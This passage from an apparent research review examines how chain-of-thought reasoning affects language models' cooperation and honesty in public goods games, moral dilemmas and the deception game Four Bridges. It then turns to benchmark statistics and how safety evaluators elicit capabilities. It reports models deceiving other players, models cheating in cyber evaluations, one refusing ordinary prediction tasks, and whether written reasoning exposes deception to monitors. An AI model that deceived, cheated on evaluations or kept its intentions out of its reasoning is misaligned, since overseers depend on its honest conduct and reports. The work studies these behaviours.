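If all seven agents join the same group, a contributed token returns only 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, to the agent that contributed it. Without sanctions, each agent gets 52 tokens per round if everyone contributes everything, and 40 if nobody contributes.

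The table shows averages over five runs, except for o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort, which had one run each. A free rider is an agent that contributes 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Contribution out of 20 | Free riders | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
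| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

All four models without built-in reasoning contributed more than any reasoning model. However, o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning effort increased. This is the only comparison in the study that varies the amount of reasoning in one model, and its result is the opposite of what the paper's title suggests. The evidence is weak because the high-effort result comes from a single run. In that run, about two-thirds of choices were contributions of at least 15 tokens, and almost a third were free riding. At medium effort, o3-mini always chose the group with sanctions and never free-rode.

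Higher contributions did not raise o3-mini's average payoff, because its agents also punished one another. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, but each token spent on punishment is lost and destroys three more. The average payoff should therefore be 40 plus 0.6 times the average contribution, minus 4 for each token that an agent spends on punishment. At high effort, contributions alone would have brought the payoff to about 47.5. The actual payoff was 37.0, which implies that each agent spent about 2.6 tokens per round on punishment. Agents would have averaged 40 if nobody had contributed or punished.

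These results also differ from those of single-round games. DeepSeek-V3 contributed in only 23% of Li and Shirado's trials, but in this study it gave 14.3 of its 20 tokens and never free-rode. GPT-4o contributed much less in Li and Shirado's game when it reasoned in writing, but its agents never free-rode in this study, where every prompt asked for written reasoning before the decision. Repetition, sanctions and the history of earlier rounds could each explain the difference.

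To explain the gap between models, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the reasons agents gave. Agents from the cooperative models were 63 percentage points more likely to argue for cooperation than agents from the defecting group, which more often referred to equilibrium or free riding. But the defecting group contained only one model, o1-mini. The written reasons also may not be what led to the choice, because an agent that has decided to contribute nothing will tend to write a justification for it.

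In one of the paper's examples, a Llama agent contributes all 20 tokens to maximise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". Taken alone, this reasoning is mistaken, because the agent gets back only a fraction of each token. The agent also expects that a large contribution may earn it rewards, which could make contributing profitable. Its reasoning is partly selfish, so a high contribution isn't proof of concern for the group.

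### Dilemmas with an honest option

A third study, however, found that reasoning made models more honest. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) gave models everyday dilemmas in which the honest choice means giving something up. In one, a manager praises the narrator for a teammate's analysis, and giving the teammate credit means losing a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. In another, a player in an online match can either report a bug and lose, or use it and win prize money. The first dilemma comes from the researchers' own dataset, DoubleBind. The second comes from an existing dataset, DailyDilemmas, to which the researchers added the costs of honesty.

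Yuan and colleagues tested three sizes of Gemma 3, two sizes of Qwen 3, Olmo 3 7B and Gemini 3 Flash. For direct answers, they measured the probabilities of "A" and "B" immediately after the dilemma. In the reasoning condition, the open models first had to reason for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences, or with no set length.

The direct answers favoured honesty about 80% of the time, and less often when honesty required a larger sacrifice. Reasoning made the models in every family more honest, and longer reasoning generally had a larger effect. Yuan and colleagues show the gains mostly in charts, but at most about 20% of the answers could change from deceptive to honest. Gemini 3 Flash also became more honest with reasoning, but its thinking level (low, medium or high) made almost no difference.

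Reasoning increased honesty partly because it reduced the models' bias towards whichever option came last. Honesty therefore increased most when the deceptive option was last. It also increased in nearly all cases when the honest option was last, so the order of the options can't explain the whole effect.

These results cover only the advice that models give. A model faces no consequences for recommending that the teammate get credit, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not capture what the model itself would do under pressure.

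### Can geometry explain the honesty?

Yuan and colleagues doubt that the models become more honest because they find good arguments for honesty. They had Gemini 3 Flash read Gemma 3 27B's chains of reasoning, cut off just before the decision, and predict what Gemma would decide. Gemini correctly predicted about 97% of the honest decisions but only 53% of the deceptive ones, which Yuan and colleagues describe as no better than chance.

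Gemini predicted deception for 53% of the reasoning chains that ended in deception and 3% of those that ended honestly. Half the chains ended in deception, so its overall accuracy was about 75%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Its predictions of deception were right about 95% of the time. The written reasoning therefore contained information about the outcome, although Gemini missed almost half of the deceptive cases.

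The cut also removed some of the most useful text. In one dilemma, a babysitter has let a vegetarian couple's child eat a chicken sandwich, and the parents ask who ate it. Gemma listed the pros and cons of each answer at length, then chose the lie that the babysitter had eaten it. Its deciding reasons, protecting the child and keeping a well-paid job, appear together in the text cut from Gemini's input.

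Yuan and colleagues propose a geometric explanation rather than one based on the arguments in the model's reasoning. A model's internal state while it processes text is a long list of numbers, which defines a point in a space with many dimensions. They suggest that honest answers occupy large, stable regions of this space and deceptive answers small, unstable ones. The state moves through the space as the model writes, so it is more likely to leave a deceptive region than an honest one.

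Their main evidence is that deceptive answers are easier to change. Rewording the dilemma, sampling a new chain of reasoning or adding noise to the internal state during reasoning changed a larger share of deceptive answers to honest ones than of honest answers to deceptive ones. For resampling, though, this follows from honest answers being more common. Suppose a model gives 80 honest and 20 deceptive answers to 100 dilemmas. On a second try the totals are the same, but 8 answers have changed in each direction. That is 10% of the honest answers and 40% of the deceptive ones, even though the model is no more honest than before. The higher rate of change is therefore not evidence that deceptive answers are especially unstable. Random disturbance makes a model more honest only if more answers change from deceptive to honest than from honest to deceptive.

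A more direct test looks at the regions themselves. Yuan and colleagues took the internal states at the end of two chains with the same outcome and moved step by step from one state to the other. They then counted how often the probability of the original answer stayed above 50% the whole way:

| Model | Between two honest chains | Between two deceptive chains |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 100% | 50% |
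| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 84% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 100% | 100% |

The results for Olmo and the larger Gemma fit the explanation, but the two 4-billion-parameter models show no gap except a small one when Yuan and colleagues added moderate noise. Yet reasoning made models in all the families more honest, so a large gap doesn't seem necessary for the effect. The result for Gemma 3 4B was different in another test, in which Yuan and colleagues asked for its answer after every sentence of reasoning. Its runs of consecutive honest answers were longer than its runs of deceptive ones.

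Two other findings fit the explanation poorly. Noise mostly had no effect on direct answers, although Yuan and colleagues reply that they added it only once for direct answers but at every step during reasoning. And in many of the dilemmas where reasoning changed the answer to an honest one, the change came before the model had written any reasoning, so it had not yet moved anywhere. The request to deliberate may have suggested that the question called for a careful moral answer. An experiment that asked the model to deliberate but didn't let it would measure this effect separately.

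### Four Bridges compares models, not amounts of reasoning

In Four Bridges, the one player who knows which room is deadly can gain by not warning the others. Casey and colleagues tested eight models and found rates of deceptive behaviour from 6% to 100%. They ran every model at its provider's default settings and did not vary reasoning effort, so the differences between models don't show whether more reasoning makes any of them more or less honest.

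A model's capability doesn't measure its reasoning effort, and it doesn't predict deception rates well either. In the GPT-5.6 family, the rates were 90% for Sol, the most capable model, 6% for Terra, and 49% for Luna, the least capable. Casey and colleagues write that more capable models in a family were not less deceptive, but Terra was much less deceptive than Luna. They also cite a study of matrix games by Taylor and Bergen (2026), which also compared different models and found more misrepresentation in those with stronger reasoning.

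An experiment that varied reasoning effort in Four Bridges would need to account for response speed, because the game runs in real time. In the baseline runs, GPT-5.6 Terra typically took 2.4 seconds per turn and had 13 turns, while Grok 4.6 took 8.7 seconds and had 4. A model that thinks longer has fewer chances to give a warning, and Casey and colleagues count silence as deception, so its deception rate could rise simply because it is slower.

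The payoffs resemble those of a public goods game. If the informed player keeps quiet and the four players choose different rooms, three of them get 2 points and one loses a point, for a total of 5. If the informed player warns the others and everyone avoids the deadly room, two players share one of the three food rooms, so the scores are 2, 2, 1 and 1, for a total of 6. If each player is equally likely to have to share, the informed player can expect 1.5 points instead of 2. A warning raises the group's total by one point but lowers the informed player's expected score by half a point.

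In the baseline runs, honesty rarely lowered a player's score, because the other players often doubted honest players and went into the deadly room anyway. It did lower the score when Casey and colleagues made an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, honest by adjusting its internal state. At the strongest setting, the model's deception rate fell from 86% to 0% and its average score fell from 1.80 to 1.27. The model ran with thinking switched off, though it wrote a short private note on each turn, so neither deception nor honesty requires long reasoning in this game.

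The prompt also affects how to interpret the rates. It tells players to maximise their score, and it tells the informed player that the others don't know about the private message. Some models seem to have taken this as a ban on sharing the message. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 noted that revealing what it knew might be against the rules. This belief can explain why a model stayed silent, but not why it proposed the deadly room to another player.

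When Casey and colleagues changed the prompts to tell all the players that one of them knew which room was deadly, GPT-5.6 Sol's deception rate dropped from 90% to 0% and Claude Opus 5's from 100% to 18%. Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 remained highly deceptive. Runs with outright false statements rose from one to 42, mostly because informed players denied having the information when asked. Telling the informed player that the room was permanently fatal had a much smaller effect, substantially changing only Claude Opus 5's deception rate, which fell to 76%.

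### Whether the findings conflict

Reasoning made several models less cooperative in games and others more honest in dilemmas. These results are compatible because a player can keep its points without lying, and players in the public goods games could not send messages. The same model could both keep its points in Li and Shirado's game and advise the narrator in DoubleBind to give the teammate credit.

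The situations also give a model different things to reason about. In a single-round public goods game, a model can easily calculate that it earns more by keeping its points, and the neutral labels "Option A" and "Option B" do not suggest that either choice is wrong. In Yuan and colleagues' dilemmas, one option is recognisably honest, and a model cannot calculate whether a teammate's credit matters more than a lost raise. A model that lists arguments for both sides may then fall back on the preference for honesty it acquired in training.

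Players in Four Bridges are told to maximise their score, as they were in the matrix games where a high τ mostly reflected defection. A model that defects or deceives after such an instruction may be doing the task as it understood it. This is closer to playing an Impostor, where the role calls for deception, than to lying without being asked to.

However, the different results can't be attributed to the situations alone, because Yuan and colleagues tested none of the models that Li and Shirado did. Presenting a game as a story also may not be enough to reverse the effect. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tried a narrative version of their prompt with Llama 3.3 70B and o1-mini, and the contrast between cooperation and defection largely remained.

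A better test would give one model the same dilemma with thinking on and off, and vary whether deception earns points and whether the prompt asks the model to maximise them. If reasoning mainly helps a model find the choice that the prompt rewards, thinking should make it more deceptive when deception earns points and the prompt asks it to maximise them. The model should instead become more honest, even under those conditions, if reasoning promotes honesty in general.

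## Why studies of the same method disagree

Researchers also disagree about which models gain from chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting. Duan et al. (GTBench) and Costarelli et al. (GameBench) conclude that it helps stronger models more. Jia et al., in a preprint on matrix games, conclude that it helps models that reason poorly and can distract better ones.

The studies disagree partly because they use the word "stronger" differently. Costarelli and colleagues call GPT-4, the bigger model, stronger than GPT-3.5. Jia and colleagues judge strength by τ, their estimate of reasoning depth, which they calculate for each game, so a model can be strong in one game and weak in another. Their preprint also lists GPT-4o among the weaker models in one passage and among the stronger ones in another.

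In GameBench, with direct prompting, GPT-4 earned 31% of the available points and the smaller GPT-3.5 earned 48%, about the same as random moves. With CoT, both earned 60%, so GPT-4 gained more because it started lower. If "stronger" means playing better before CoT, GPT-3.5 was the stronger model, and GameBench supports the preprint's claim rather than GTBench's.

### How much chance can explain

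Duan and colleagues give no margin of error for their CoT comparison, but a rough one is easy to work out. (What follows is approximate arithmetic, not a result from GTBench.) Suppose two equal players play 50 matches without draws. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured value and the true one, is 0.07 for the win rate. Normalized Relative Advantage (NRA) is twice the win rate minus one, so its standard error is about 0.14. Averaging over ten games divides this by √10, and comparing two such averages multiplies it by √2:

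$$2\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} \approx 0.14, \qquad \frac{0.14}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 0.045, \qquad 1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times 0.045 \approx 0.12$$

A difference between two prompting methods therefore has to exceed about 0.12 to stand out from chance at the usual 95% level. Of the six CoT comparisons in GTBench, only Llama-2-70b's drop of 0.13 is that large. Even that is weak evidence, because if CoT had no effect, at least one of six independent comparisons would pass the threshold about a quarter of the time. The largest gain in these comparisons was 0.03, which would be statistically significant only with about 850 matches per game for each method.

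The true margin could be smaller or larger than 0.12. Draws reduce it, and so do games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma if the two players usually earn similar amounts. Repetition increases it, and Duan and colleagues ran the models at a low temperature, so two models may play almost the same game of Connect Four repeatedly. In the extreme case, the 50 matches would contain only two different games, one for each starting player, and the standard error for Connect Four alone would be about 0.7.

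Chance is at least as large a problem for τ, which is estimated from 30 choices per game. A model that has a five-in-six chance of defecting in each trial of the baseline Prisoner's Dilemma would defect in 25 of 30 trials on average, but in about a fifth of such 30-trial sets it would defect 22 times or fewer, or 28 times or more. With γ held at 1, 22 defections give a τ of about 1 and 28 give a τ of about 3, so chance alone could produce the pattern that the preprint credits to CoT.

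### Opponents that hide a difference

A method can make a model better without changing its score, if the opponent is far too strong or far too weak. Under the Bradley-Terry model, suppose that a new prompt raises a player's rating by 0.5, about as much as CoT raised GPT-3.5's in GameBench:

| Chance of winning before | Chance of winning after | Extra wins in 50 matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 0.3 |
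| 50% | 62% | 6 |
| 95% | 97% | 1 |

GTBench's board-game matches against tree search can't show whether one reasoning method is better than another, because every method scored −1, meaning it lost every match. A player who loses 50 matches out of 50 could still have a true win rate of up to about 6%, so the methods could differ in strength even though their scores are the same.

Testing against a random opponent can also hide improvement, because such an opponent rarely exploits mistakes. GPT-4's errors in GTBench included many missed threats. If a model fails to block a winning square in tic-tac-toe and five squares are empty, a random player takes the winning square only one time in five. A prompt that completely fixed this fault would therefore raise the model's score only slightly. Costarelli and colleagues preferred matches against the random player in GameBench because they were cheap.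 The problem matters less there, since several models barely beat the random player.

The best opponent for comparing two prompts is one that wins about half the time, but that opponent differs from model to model. A benchmark that uses the same opponent for every model therefore measures the difference between prompts accurately for some models and hardly at all for others.

### More computation and different instructions

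The methods in GTBench also differ in how much text the model writes. A direct answer takes a few tokens, a CoT answer can take up to 1,024, and self-consistency uses five CoT answers. Tree of Thoughts, with three responses at each of its four stages, would take 12 responses per move. If one of these methods had clearly won, we couldn't tell whether its structure or the extra computation was responsible. Since they mostly didn't help, the results show only that writing more text is not enough to improve play.

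Studies also use "CoT" for quite different instructions. GTBench tells the model to think about its situation and then choose an action "to set up advantages". GameBench asks it to reason about which action will "maximize your probability of winning". Like the CoT prompt for the matrix games, this prompt states a goal as well as asking for reasoning.

GPT-3.5 offers a rare direct comparison, because both benchmarks used the same version of it, gpt-3.5-turbo-1106. In GTBench, GPT-3.5 with CoT scored 0.02 against GPT-3.5 with direct prompting, which is equivalent to winning 51% of matches. GameBench's ratings imply that it should win 63%. A difference in the model's strength can't explain this gap. The games, the wording and chance all could, and the two benchmarks changed all of them at once. (The GPT-4 versions were different, so the same comparison doesn't work there.)

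### One game can decide the average

GameBench's claim that CoT helps GPT-4 more than GPT-3.5 depends heavily on Air, Land and Sea, where GPT-4 lost every match with direct prompting and earned 81% of the points with CoT. The table shows the average rise in score, counting each game equally:

| Games included | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| All except Air, Land and Sea | 0.15 | 0.12 |

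Without that one card game, the two models gain almost the same amount.

Costarelli and colleagues recognise that their overall rating is too sensitive to a single game. They suggest using factor analysis, the statistical method behind IQ scores, to look for a common ability underlying the results in different games. But with only seven players, this would be very unstable. Their other suggestions, scoring each type of reasoning separately or dropping the overall rating, are more practical.

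Averages in GTBench hide differences of the same kind. Playing against GPT-3.5 with direct prompting, DeepSeek-LLM-67b scored 0.10 in the four board games, slightly ahead of GPT-4, and −0.17 in the other six games, level with Llama-2-70b. By the rough arithmetic above, this difference is too large to be due to chance. The model would rank near the top of a benchmark made only of board games and near the bottom of one made only of card games, auctions and dilemmas.

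### Games the model already knows

GTBench uses famous games such as tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, while GameBench avoids such games. Familiarity could change the effect of CoT in either direction. A model may recall a good opening move without reasoning, which leaves CoT little to add, or it may recall advice that doesn't apply.

One failed CoT answer in GTBench looks like the second case. With four matches left in Nim, GPT-3.5 wrote that it should leave a multiple of 4, then listed 3, 7, 11 and 15. Multiples of 4 matter in a simpler game with one pile, where players take at most three matches per turn and whoever takes the last one wins. In another answer, GPT-3.5 wrote that three matches remained and tried to take six.

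If CoT helps most in unfamiliar games, GPT-4 should gain more from it in GameBench than in GTBench, and it did. But the opponents, prompts and versions of GPT-4 also differed. Costarelli and colleagues propose measuring familiarity directly by putting a strategy guide in the prompt and seeing how much the model improves. A large improvement would suggest that the model didn't already know the strategy, though a guide also helps more in games whose strategy is easy to put into words.

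### Where CoT helps outside games

Studies of other tasks suggest where CoT might help in games. *To CoT or not to CoT* (Sprague et al., 2024) combined results from over 100 papers with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. CoT brought large gains mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, it made almost no difference unless the question or the model's answer contained an equals sign. When the researchers separated planning a solution from carrying it out, they found that much of the gain came from carrying out symbolic steps more accurately, which a conventional solver did better still.

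On this evidence, CoT should help most in games that depend mainly on calculation. The solver result fits poker, where ToolPoker played far better when a solver chose its moves. Nim fits less well, because it is pure calculation and GPT-4 with CoT still won no matches against tree search, perhaps because one mistake in a long calculation is enough to lose. The evidence is also of little use for judging whether CoT helps a model predict another player, because exam questions don't react to the model's answers.

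Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, tested models on tasks from psychology at which people do worse when they think in words. They found three kinds on which CoT hurts models too. In one case, OpenAI's o1-preview was 36.3% less accurate than GPT-4o answering directly, though some of that drop may come from differences in the two models' training. The study offers a useful way to predict where reasoning will hurt, but applying it to a game against an opponent would first require evidence that human players do worse at that game when they deliberate.

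### Finding hidden rules

In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) asked models to work out the rules of games from records of play, without playing the games themselves. In the chess version, the model reads 10 to 12 moves on a board with 8 to 15 squares per side. Some pieces follow ordinary rules, while others follow invented ones, such as moving any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. The other versions have hidden rules in Texas Hold'em, a dice game and blackjack.

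Most models found over 90% of the ordinary rules. On one invented chess rule, models without built-in reasoning, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, were right 55–65% of the time, while their reasoning counterparts were right less than 25% of the time. But the pairs are not well matched. The test used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which is far smaller than DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o also judged whether each answer, including its own, matched the true rule.

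Jin and colleagues then read the failed reasoning of three models. The most common fault, in 40–61% of failures depending on the game and model, was arithmetic where it didn't belong, such as treating card suits as numbers. This complements what Sprague and colleagues found: a habit that helps with equations can mislead a model when the pattern isn't numerical. (Some of the invented rules do involve numbers, such as a poker hand of five consecutive primes, so avoiding arithmetic altogether would be a mistake too.)

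To explain why longer reasoning can hurt, Jin and colleagues describe it as a series of corrections to a belief. Each step removes part of the remaining error *e* and adds some noise:

$$e_k = (1 - \gamma\alpha)\,e_{k-1} + \gamma\varepsilon_k$$

Here α measures how well the step addresses the real problem, ε is the noise, and γ is how far the model shifts its belief. (This γ is unrelated to the one in the matrix games.) The researchers claim to prove that the expected squared error always falls and then rises, which would give every problem a single best length of reasoning.

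The equation gives this result only if later steps are worse than earlier ones. Suppose that all steps are alike and the squared error starts at 1, with γ = 0.5, α = 1 and a noise variance of 0.1. The expected squared error then falls to 0.275, 0.094 and 0.048, and levels off at about 0.033. If α instead dropped to 0 after the fourth step, each further step would add 0.025 to the error. So it matters whether a model's later steps are still about the problem.

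The experiments support the same conclusion. Stopping at the wrong length accounted for less than 8% of failures. Limiting the reasoning to 1,000 tokens helped moderately, but combining the limit with a fixed template and worked examples raised accuracy on several invented rules in chess and dice by 20–40%. With all three measures, the reasoning models did better than the non-reasoning models in most of the games.

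The study by Jin and colleagues is more relevant to strategic play than an exam is, because working out a hidden rule from a few moves resembles working out an opponent's habits from a few hands. Unlike the rule, though, an opponent's habits may change once the model has guessed them. Jin and colleagues also graded only the rule the model stated, and a model can play well without being able to state what it has noticed.

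### Reasoning about other people, and for how long

The evidence on social reasoning is mixed. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, reports that extended thinking helps with questions about what a speaker really means, because the model reconsiders its first, literal reading. On some other trick questions, extended thinking leads the model to abandon a correct first answer. By contrast, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) finds that long deliberation is associated with failure on tasks about what other people know and believe. That association alone is weak evidence that long deliberation causes failure, because harder questions lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes. Limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced the problem, which is stronger evidence. The study also found that models often worked backwards from the answer options to justify one of them,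 a shortcut that a game with a list of legal moves might encourage too.

Reviews of reasoning length suggest how both claims about CoT could be partly right. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises with length and then falls. According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), Wu and colleagues found that the best length gets shorter as models become more capable. Three paragraphs of reasoning might then suit a moderately capable model but be too long for a strong one, while a very small model can't carry out the steps at all. It is unclear whether this happens in games. In GENSTRAT's matched deals, frontier models did slightly better with more thinking, so if performance does eventually fall, the thinking budgets tested may have been too small to show it.

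### A comparison that could settle the dispute

Researchers would have to measure a model's strength separately from its improvement to find out whether CoT helps stronger or weaker models more. They could rate each model with direct prompting in one set of matches, then measure the gain from CoT in a second set with a new direct-prompting baseline. That way, bad luck in the first set would not make a model seem to gain more from CoT.

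Both methods should play identical deals from both seats, as in GENSTRAT. In board games, random opening positions would serve the same purpose and stop the models from repeating one game. An illegal move should lose the match. Identical deals would halve the number of matches required if they gave the two methods' results a correlation of 0.5.

Studies should give methods equal token budgets where that makes sense. CoT, self-consistency and Tree of Thoughts could each be tested with 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens per move, which would show whether one method is better or only uses more tokens. Direct prompting can't use such a budget, so researchers would have to use a control in its place there, with the model writing irrelevant text like the dots that Wei and colleagues used. They would also need to check how much the model writes in the direct condition, because *Towards a Mechanistic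 Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* notes that some models reason at length even when told to answer directly. Testing several wordings of each prompt, all naming the same goal, would separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of a particular phrase.

Each model should face several opponents, including one of similar skill and one that adapts to its play. Using newly generated games would rule out remembered strategies, and including a few famous games would show how much familiarity matters.

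To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 in NRA, a study needs about 160 matches per game and method if it averages over ten games, but almost 1,600 if it tests each game separately. Using identical deals might reduce the second figure to about 800. If the per-game results showed that the gain from CoT rose or fell with a model's strength in most of the games and against most of the opponents, they would be good evidence for one side of the disagreement. If the direction changed from game to game, there would be no general answer to whether CoT helps stronger models more.

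## What the results mean for safety evaluations

Researchers who compare two prompts can get a fair result even if neither prompt brings out a model's best play. A safety evaluator has a harder job, because people may later use the model with better prompts, more tools and more computing power than the evaluator tried. The evaluator also wants to know whether the model would deceive people unasked, which a win rate doesn't show. Reasoning could help in four quite different ways:

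- Reasoning methods could bring out a model's full strategic ability.
- Written reasoning could show evaluators when a model is deceiving someone.
- Reasoning could make a model behave better under test.
- Reasoning could help a model that acts as a judge to detect deception.

Evidence for one of these claims isn't evidence for the others. For example, a model might bluff better after reasoning at length, yet write nothing that reveals the bluff.

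### Why a low score is not an upper bound

Costarelli and colleagues built GameBench partly to measure risk. They call strategic reasoning a dangerous capability, especially in autonomous agents, and suggest that models that play GameBench well may also pose more risk. Because the models scored poorly in unfamiliar games, they conclude that autonomous agents currently pose a low risk, but they warn that better scaffolds could raise it.

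The scores measure how well GPT-4 played with direct prompting, CoT and a shallow version of RAP. A fourth method might have done much better, so the scores don't support the conclusion that the risk is low. Costarelli and colleagues doubt that CoT is the best scaffold and leave the search for a better one open.

A model's first score can be well below what it can achieve with help. In poker, GPT-5.5 lost less than half as much with PokerSkill's expert advice as with an ordinary prompt. A risk assessment should count this improvement because a person who misuses a model can also give it expert advice, but a test of what GPT-5.5 can work out alone should discount it.

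### How much computing power to allow

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured how scores change when models can write more before they stop. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, 10 to 1,000 times the usual budget, on tasks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. When a model's text grew too long, the code replaced the earlier part with a summary. Models could submit up to 999 answers. In half of the runs they were told whether each answer was correct, and in the other half they got only an acknowledgement.

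On several benchmarks, scores kept rising well beyond the usual token budgets. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, one simulated cyberattack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. On shorter cyber tasks, AISI estimated the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For one recent model, this rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. If a score is still rising when the test ends, AISI treats it as a lower bound.

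Game results may rise less than AISI's did. AISI's gains seem largest where a model can check its own work, for example by running code, and on a set of medical questions every model's performance levelled off within the usual budget. A poker player can't test a bluff before making it or take it back afterwards. In GENSTRAT's matched deals, high effort added only about 0.29 chips per game to the margin.

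A score can also stay flat because of how the test is set up. McFadyen and colleagues note that time limits, caps on the number of turns and poor handling of long texts can stop a model from using a larger budget. GTBench, for example, limits each answer to 1,024 tokens. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, suggests that a plain score is enough when extra spending hardly changes it, and that otherwise the measure must take spending into account. An evaluator therefore has to test several budgets before choosing how to report the result.

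### Current guidance on elicitation

Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance, and regulators have begun to require it. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the EU's code of practice for AI developers must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, suited to the model's expected use and to the people who might misuse it. This can include extra computing power, scaffolds, tools, prompts and further training.

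AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* includes a checklist in which researchers choose a baseline, run a pilot, and keep test answers from leaking into development. They then try every prompting technique that could help, including CoT, and report the methods that failed. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as training with 5 to 20 times the compute would.

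An older set of guidelines from METR (2024) is useful for deciding which failures to fix. METR divides them into three kinds, which fit the game studies as follows:

| Kind of failure | Meaning | Example from the game studies |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | An easy fix exists and works on nearly all tasks | GPT-3.5 refuses to predict other players' behaviour |
| Real | No obvious fix exists | GPT-4 plans well but overlooks an immediate loss |
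| Tradeoff | A fix helps on this task but may hurt on others | A model thinks so long in a real-time game that it rarely gets to speak |

METR advises correcting spurious failures even during the final test, or counting those runs as successes. GameBench instead has no RAP result for GPT-3.5, so it doesn't show what the model could have done if it had stopped refusing. Illegal moves in GTBench are harder to classify. A move in the wrong format is a spurious failure, but a move based on misreading the board is probably a real one. GTBench excludes matches with either kind.

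Evaluators must read the transcripts to tell whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or for another reason. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covered 6,390 transcripts and found refusals and faulty use of tools. Someone who looked only at the scores would take these as evidence that the model lacked the ability.

METR also expects evaluators to let a model at least try CoT and to use the version that performs best. The second requirement matters for games because Llama-2-70b played worse with CoT in GTBench, so an evaluator who tested it only with CoT would have underestimated it.

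The best scaffold may also differ between models. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's simple scaffolds with two that AI companies had optimised for their own models. METR's were a simple ReAct loop and Triframe, which resembles Tree of Thoughts in that some copies of the model suggest several actions and others rate them. Across repeated resamples of the results, Claude Code beat ReAct 50.7% of the time with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe 14.5% of the time with GPT-5. Neither difference was significant. Preliminary data also suggested that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe.

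By contrast, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who analysed a public leaderboard of AI agents, argue that the scaffold can matter nearly as much as the model. Both findings can be right, because METR compared scaffolds that already gave the model what it needed, whereas the Impostors in the Minecraft version of Among Us killed nobody until they had a map.

### The risk of picking a lucky scaffold

An evaluator who tries many scaffolds and reports the best score can make the opposite mistake and overestimate the model. Suppose that five scaffolds are equally good and each truly wins 50% of its matches. (These figures are illustrative arithmetic, not results from a study.) Over 50 matches, the standard error of each win rate is about 7 percentage points, and the largest of five draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.163 standard deviations above the mean. The best observed win rate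 will therefore average about

$$0.5 + 1.163 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} \approx 0.58$$

A model that wins half its matches whichever scaffold it uses has about a 10% chance of winning at least 30 of 50 matches with any one scaffold. If an evaluator tests five scaffolds for 50 matches each and reports only the best result, the chance of reporting a win rate of 60% or more is about 41%.

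Evaluators can fix this by choosing the scaffold on one set of games and measuring it on another. In the example, the chosen scaffold would average 50% on the new games. Under METR's guidelines, evaluators likewise improve the agent on a development set and take the final score from a test set. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that the evaluator has fitted the agent to the development tasks.

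Testing the chosen scaffold on new games removes the overestimate but can still underestimate what the model can do. Suppose instead that one scaffold has a true win rate of 60% and the other four have 50%. After 50 matches each, the best scaffold has the highest observed win rate only about 63% of the time. The scaffold the evaluator picks would therefore average about 56% on new games, below the 60% the model can reach. Playing more matches before choosing a scaffold reduces this problem.

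Evaluators can easily produce a second set of games with a generator such as the one behind GENSTRAT. They should also change the opponents, since a scaffold can do well by exploiting one opponent's habits. Suspicion-Agent, for example, won most of its chips from a single program that always called.

Scores can also be too high because a model cheats. According to AISI, researchers found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. METR's comparison of scaffolds included an automated search for cheating, followed by a manual check of the flagged runs.

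### Written reasoning as evidence of deception

Evaluators already rely on the reasoning that models write before acting. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR judged that further development would pose a low risk of the kinds it examined. It drew on test results, the model's reasoning, and OpenAI's statements about matters such as training and elicitation. If a model can leave its intentions out of its reasoning, that reasoning is weaker evidence for such a judgment.

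Reasoning that reveals a plan to deceive is much stronger evidence of deception than reasoning that reveals nothing is of honesty. Gemini 3 Flash predicted deception for 53% of Gemma's deceptive chains and 3% of its honest ones. Suppose a reader with these error rates checks a model that deceives in 10% of cases. The chance that the model will deceive rises to about 66% if the reader predicts deception, but falls only to about 5% if the reader predicts honesty.

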